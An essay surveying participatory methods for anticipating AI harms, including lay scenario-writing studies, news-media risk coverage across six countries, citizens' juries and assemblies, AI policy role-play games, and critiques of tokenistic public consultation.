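In *Anticipating Impacts* (2023), Kimon Kieslich, Nicholas Diakopoulos and Natali Helberger asked 119 news readers, content creators and technology developers to write scenarios about how generative AI could harm the news and what might be done about it. The three groups expected somewhat different harms. Someone writing a story about job losses has to include a character who decides to dismiss somebody and a reason for doing so, and these details supply some of the social causes that a list of harms leaves out. The researchers wanted the stories to be plausible and explicitly did not treat them as predictions.

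Writing and reading hundreds of stories is slow, so Julia Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos had GPT-4 write them for *Simulating Policy Impacts* (2024). For each type of harm, the model wrote a story of about 300 words set in the United States in 2029, then rewrote it as though a transparency rule from the EU's AI Act were in force. 234 people rated the stories for severity, plausibility, scale and effects on vulnerable groups. They thought the rule would reduce harm to workers and to well-being but do little for social cohesion or security.

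The instructions to the model limit what such ratings can show. The first story "should depict the risks or negative impacts" of AI and leave them unresolved, so it has to contain a harm. The second assumes the law has already been passed. In *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026), which uses the same approach to compare policies, the model has to rewrite the story given that certain measures "were enacted via legislation". One measure would require news publishers to provide tools to identify articles written by AI.

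In reality, publishers might lobby against the measure, or the regulator might lack the staff to enforce it. These social causes appear in the story only if the language model happens to generate them. A researcher could easily fix this by adding a third version in which the law passes but nobody enforces it.

*Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI* (2025) describes a way to assign responsibility for addressing imagined harms. Lay people consider which company, agency or other group should take which action, and say which actions matter most. The researchers then summarize the results in short fact sheets for policymakers. These are more useful to officials than a collection of stories, but officials can still ignore them.

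### What newspapers report

Journalists report on harm, and they don't work for the companies they write about. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos studied articles published in six countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They used GPT-4o to extract 36,793 descriptions of negative effects from 12,385 articles and sort them into the seven domains of MIT's AI Risk Repository. The table covers three of these domains and shows the share of each country's articles that mentioned each one. An article could count in more than one domain.

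| Country | Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Malicious use | Discrimination and toxic content |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 44.6% | 32.5% | 24.2% |
| United States | 37.3% | 31.1% | 20.2% |
| United Kingdom | 36.8% | 38.0% | 21.2% |
| Australia | 34.5% | 38.6% | 20.5% |
| India | 28.9% | 34.5% | 15.5% |
| Israel | 25.1% | 34.9% | 25.9% |

An American company that relied on American newspapers would therefore rank its priorities differently from one that relied on British or Australian papers. But these differences reflect what editors chose to publish, and the true risks could be the same in all six countries.

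American outlets also differed by political leaning. Those that a media-rating website classed as right-wing mentioned malicious use in 43.1% of their articles, compared with 36.2% for left-wing outlets. Right-wing outlets also mentioned discrimination more often (36.1% compared with 24.9%), but mentioned socioeconomic and environmental harm less often (25.7% compared with 36.7%).

The same heading could cover opposite fears, so an assessor who counted only the headings would wrongly conclude that left-wing and right-wing outlets agreed. Under malicious use, right-wing outlets warned that the government would use AI to "push a leftist agenda", while left-wing outlets warned that people would use it to promote the far right. Under discrimination, some right-wing articles complained of bias against conservatives, and some left-wing articles described a mortgage algorithm that rejected applicants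 of color.

Allaham and colleagues collected only English-language articles, and could download only 31,252 of the 178,172 they had selected, partly because of paywalls. They published results only for the seven broad domains, so, like the 73% figure from the AI Risk Repository's first version, these results can't show how often competition between developers or concentrated power comes up.

### Citizens who deliberate

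People learn little while filling in a questionnaire alone. Organisers of citizens' forums give participants balanced information, access to experts and time to argue before asking what they think.

In November 2014, a network of universities and science museums held two one-day forums for NASA, in Phoenix and Boston. Nearly 200 residents discussed how to detect dangerous asteroids, how to defend Earth against them and how to reach Mars. They also compared two designs for a mission to bring asteroid material into orbit around the Moon. The spacecraft could capture a whole small asteroid or pick up a boulder from a larger one. David Tomblin and colleagues later described the forums as an experiment in bringing public deliberation into engineering.

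NASA chose the boulder in March 2015. The forums took place early enough to influence this decision, but NASA also had engineering reasons for it, including the chance to test more of the technology needed for Mars. We can't tell from the order of events whether the public changed anybody's mind at NASA. In 2017 a new administration dropped the mission, so politics mattered more than the engineering or the forums.

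Two British citizens' juries had a clearer effect on AI policy. In 2019, 36 people in Manchester and Coventry spent five days considering whether an AI system should be as accurate as possible or able to explain its decisions. They mostly preferred accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys to patients, but gave explanations at least as much weight for recruitment and criminal justice. Britain's data protection regulator, which had helped commission the juries, drew on their findings in its 2020 guidance on explaining AI decisions. The juries identified specific uses for which people would accept unexplained decisions, whereas an engineer might have guessed only that context matters.

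Later panels addressed broader questions, and it is harder to trace what happened to their recommendations. Eleven members of the public followed the events around the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park and asked for citizens to have a central role in governing AI. In 2024, sixty randomly chosen Belgians met over three weekends to advise on European AI policy.

Randomly chosen citizens are worth asking because they can say which risks they would accept. But nurses who use a diagnostic program every day, or content moderators, would be more likely to correct a technical assessment, as Wynne's sheep farmers did.

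### Playing the other side

In a role-play exercise, officials and experts take on someone else's role, make decisions, and deal with how others respond. In *Intelligence Rising*, a game about the future of AI, teams represent leading AI companies and governments such as the United States and China. In each round, they choose policies and pick which technologies to develop from the designers' map of possible advances. Facilitators then decide what happens.

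Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues, including Alexander Saeri of the MIT Delphi study, described what they saw in 43 games over four years. Races between teams repeatedly made the situation less stable. Teams often reached international agreements, but these were fragile. Companies' interests clashed with those of their governments, poor cybersecurity affected who was ahead, and unexpected crises could change everyone's plans.

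The game includes treaties, thefts and quarrels between a company and its own government, all of which Armstrong and colleagues' mathematical model of a race leaves out. But the game is only weak evidence that these events will happen. The findings come from facilitators' experience of games they helped run, and players in a game about competing for powerful AI will probably compete. The designers could test how much the rules shape the results by giving half the teams a version in which AI progress slows down or rivals gain little from being first.

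RAND has run a different kind of exercise, called "The Day After", since the early 1990s. Players first face a crisis some years in the future, then deal with its consequences, and finally return to the present to decide what the government should do to prevent the crisis. In a 1995 version, American officials and company executives dealt with a Persian Gulf crisis, set in 2000, in which cyberattacks hit American and Saudi targets. They had trouble determining who was attacking and who in Washington was in charge. Much of the threatened infrastructure also belonged to private companies.

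RAND recommended stronger White House leadership, and in 1996 President Clinton set up a commission on protecting critical infrastructure. The exercise may have contributed, but so did other events, especially the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing.

RAND has since adapted the format to AI. In a game described in 2025, players acted as senior American security officials responding to deadly cyberattacks on Los Angeles. They had to consider whether a foreign state, terrorists or AI acting on its own had carried out the attacks, because the right response depended heavily on who was responsible.

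### Did any scenario change a decision?

The most striking example is *The World Set Free*, H. G. Wells's 1914 novel about atomic war. *The Pumpkin or the Tiger* (Guston, 2012) recounts that the physicist Leo Szilard read it in 1932 and, a year later, worked out how a nuclear chain reaction might release energy. He later recalled that he had not wanted the idea to become public, because Wells had shown him what it would mean. But in 1939 Szilard got Einstein to write to President Roosevelt about the possibility of a bomb. The foresight that first made Szilard cautious may also have helped to start the programme that built the weapon.

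This is also one memorable case that Guston chose to illustrate an argument, and nobody records how often scientists read novels that don't influence their work. Evidence for organised exercises is thinner. Guston's 2011 slides list changes in research agendas and laboratory practice as outcomes of anticipatory governance, but give no measurements. The two American centres that studied nanotechnology in society received about $25 million over ten years. Research of this kind made up less than 1% of federal spending on nanotechnology, so even a successful programme might have had few visible effects.

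Scoring the scenarios is difficult too. RAND's 1995 exercise imagined a crisis in 2000 that didn't happen, so a strict grader would call the exercise a failure. A more generous grader might credit it with remarkable foresight, because in 2012 a virus wiped about 30,000 computers at Saudi Arabia's national oil company, and American officials blamed Iran, the opponent in RAND's scenario.

Nobody seems to have systematically scored the lay scenarios about AI either. It would be possible, since Barnett's stories are set in 2029. Organisers of future exercises could make scoring easier by asking writers for two or three checkable claims, such as "at least one large newspaper will publish mostly AI-written articles without saying so". They would also need engineers' scenarios for comparison and judges to score both sets blind, as in the proposed trial of mixed panels.

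A supporter of anticipatory governance could object that a good scenario prevents the harm it describes and would then count as a miss. Organisers could avoid this problem by measuring preparation directly. For instance, six months after a cyberattack game, they could run a surprise drill and compare officials who had played with similar officials who had not.

### Who chooses the question?

Selin (2014), in *Negotiating Plausibility*, points out that organisers of such exercises have to decide who counts as a stakeholder and how to establish what is plausible. Both choices can determine the result in advance. For example, if the organisers consider a corrupt regulator implausible, participants will not discuss one.

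Sponsors have the same power. In 2023, Meta commissioned Stanford researchers to run a deliberative forum in which 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed how AI chatbots should behave. The researchers measured opinions before and after, so the method was better than an ordinary survey. But a company can sincerely want to know how its chatbot should behave without wanting to ask whether the company itself has too much power.

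Anthropic's experiment of the same year led to a small but identifiable change. About 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on principles for a chatbot, and the company trained an experimental model on the result. In March 2024 it said it had added one principle from this research, on respect for disability rights, to the principles for its commercial models. The public had influenced how the product treats people, but the company's executives still decided when to release it.

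Critics call the worst cases of public participation decoration, because an organisation can invite the public in, publicise the meeting and carry on as before. Sherry Arnstein's "A Ladder of Citizen Participation" (1969) is the classic version of this criticism. It ranks participation from manipulation and therapy at the bottom to citizen control at the top, with consultation without power in the middle, under "tokenism".

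At the workshop recorded by the National Academies, Kenneth Holstein of Carnegie Mellon University said that frontline workers and community members who take part in AI projects rarely get the power to shape how developers measure a system. Alex Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology gave the example of New York City, which requires audits of automated hiring tools for bias by race, ethnicity and sex. Campaigners asked why the audits did not cover disability and were told it would be too hard to measure, so the gap remained.

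Britain's 2003 national debate on GM crops shows a disagreement about power more clearly. More than 36,000 people returned questionnaires, and most were hostile to the crops. The organisers suspected that volunteers were not typical, so they also recruited 77 people who had not volunteered. These people had milder views at first, but became more worried as they learned more. In 2004 the government still conditionally approved one GM maize, which the manufacturer soon withdrew because of the conditions.

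Opponents could say that the debate had been only for show. Ministers could reply that voters had elected them to decide, and that a questionnaire is not a referendum. Both sides have a point, and the government could have avoided much of the argument by saying beforehand what the debate could change.

Defenders of participation mostly propose giving participants more power and involving them earlier. Holstein wants people who know the work to help define success before anyone builds the tool. Givens suggests advisory councils drawn from affected groups and more openness about company policies, since people can't respond to decisions they don't know about.

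Ireland's citizens' assembly on abortion, which began in 2016, shows what public participation can achieve when officials commit more firmly to considering the results. Parliament had agreed in advance to consider the assembly's report, and the government had agreed to respond to each recommendation. In 2017, 64% of the voting members supported allowing abortion without restricting the reasons for it. In a referendum the following year, 66% of voters chose to remove the constitutional ban.

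An assembly on AI could work similarly. Before the first meeting, the government or company would name the decision at stake, let the members add their own questions, and set a date for a written answer to each recommendation. If the members asked who could overrule the company's safety team, the company would have to answer or publicly refuse.
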